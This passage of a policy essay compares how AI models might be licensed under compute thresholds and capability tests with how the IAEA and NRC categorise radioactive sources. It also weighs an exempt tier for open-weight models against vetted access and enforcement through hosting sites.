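ControlAI, a campaign group that wants limits on superintelligence, proposes licensing developers whose models exceed certain compute thresholds "and general intelligence benchmarks". If the rule covers only models that exceed both, it misses small but dangerous ones. If exceeding either is enough, someone has to test every model against the benchmarks. Testing only models above a compute threshold costs less, but it still misses the small ones.

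The IAEA also starts with a number and then applies judgment:

| Step | Radioactive source | AI model under a combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial measure | A/D ratio | Training compute |
| Reasons to move up | Poor accident record, frequent handling | Dangerous abilities in tests |
| Reasons to move down | Few people can get close to it | Weaker abilities than its compute suggests |
| Result | Category | Safeguards the developer must have |

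EU law comes close to this pattern because it allows exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. But the IAEA's first step determines much more of the final classification. The National Academies count about 72,000 cobalt-60 sources in Categories 1 and 2 in the United States, and a regulator can rank any of them with one division, whereas from the first step for an AI model, a regulator learns only whether to begin testing.

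The evidence for the second step is also weaker in AI. When the IAEA moved radiography sources up a category, it had decades of accident reports to draw from. AI evaluators have had few serious accidents to study and must infer from tests what people might do with a model.

The IAEA's list of common uses of radioactive sources is worth copying. A regulator with a new radiography source can look up its category without repeating the agency's analysis. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of model types that need testing at any amount of compute, such as models trained on virus genomes or built to find software flaws. When evaluators find a dangerous skill in a large model, the regulator could also require a short test for that skill in smaller models. This would leave fewer dangerous models untested below the compute threshold, without requiring a full evaluation of every model.

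### An exempt tier for open-weight models

Kumar and Manning suggest that as more models cross fixed compute thresholds, regulators could keep the workload manageable by excluding some of them. The EU already excuses providers of many smaller open-source models from part of the paperwork. A full exempt tier would go further and let anyone publish, download and modify a qualifying model without approval.

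A test for exempting AI models could start from the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case for exempt quantities, in which someone inhales the entire amount. For an open-weight model, testers would assume that a user removes every safeguard, retrains the model for a harmful purpose and connects it to the best available tools. The model would be exempt if it still gave no meaningful help in causing severe harm.

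The test would need a margin, because someone may find a better way to use the model after its release. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. To allow for a 20-fold improvement, the top of the range Heim and Koessler cite, a regulator would exempt only models trained with less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It would have to lower that figure for later models as training methods improved.

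Experience under supervision could also help. According to the NRC, early smoke detectors went mainly to factories, public buildings and warehouses, and the Commission exempted homeowners only later. An AI developer could similarly host a model for some months and publish its weights only if no serious misuse came to light. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, so some delay already existed.

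Supporters of open release would want a generous exemption. Özcan and her co-authors report that these supporters value open science and wider access, and that some believe public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing does. Some companies also expect a free model to increase demand for their other products. The software platform GitHub recorded nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, with a sharp increase in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Direct evidence of the economic value of advanced open-weight models is still scarce.

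Supporters can also appeal to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Bommasani cites the International AI Safety Report as evidence of a broad consensus that openness should be judged this way, although experts disagree about how large the added risk is. By this standard, a regulator could exempt any model that was only slightly more capable than those already public. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long series of small steps could end with a dangerous model even though every release passed the test. The NRC's policy of considering the combined dose from all exempt products guards against a similar problem, so an exempt tier for AI should also have a fixed upper limit on capability.

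Those who favor limits emphasize that a release is irreversible. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) lists "Doesn't exempt open source?" among its criteria for judging AI proposals. Özcan and her co-authors would keep most models open but let only vetted researchers download the most dangerous ones, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use a model in a closed environment without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

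Vetted access resembles a specific license but is more fragile, because one leak would make the restriction useless. It best suits models just above the exempt tier, where a leak would be harmful but not catastrophic.

Whichever side sets the limit, developers would need a common test. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons. The same year, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an update to its open-weight model R1 that scored higher on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check this before publishing the update.

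In the United States, a developer might argue that a mandatory license to publish weights violates the First Amendment, an argument that isn't open to someone who wants to own cesium. The license would also be difficult to enforce across borders, because anyone can download a model from a server abroad, whereas a foreign smoke detector reaches American homes through a licensed importer.

The nearest equivalent to an importer is a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which had more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. A security company already scans models there for hidden malicious code. The site could not test every model for dangerous knowledge, but it could refuse to host a large new model without a test report.
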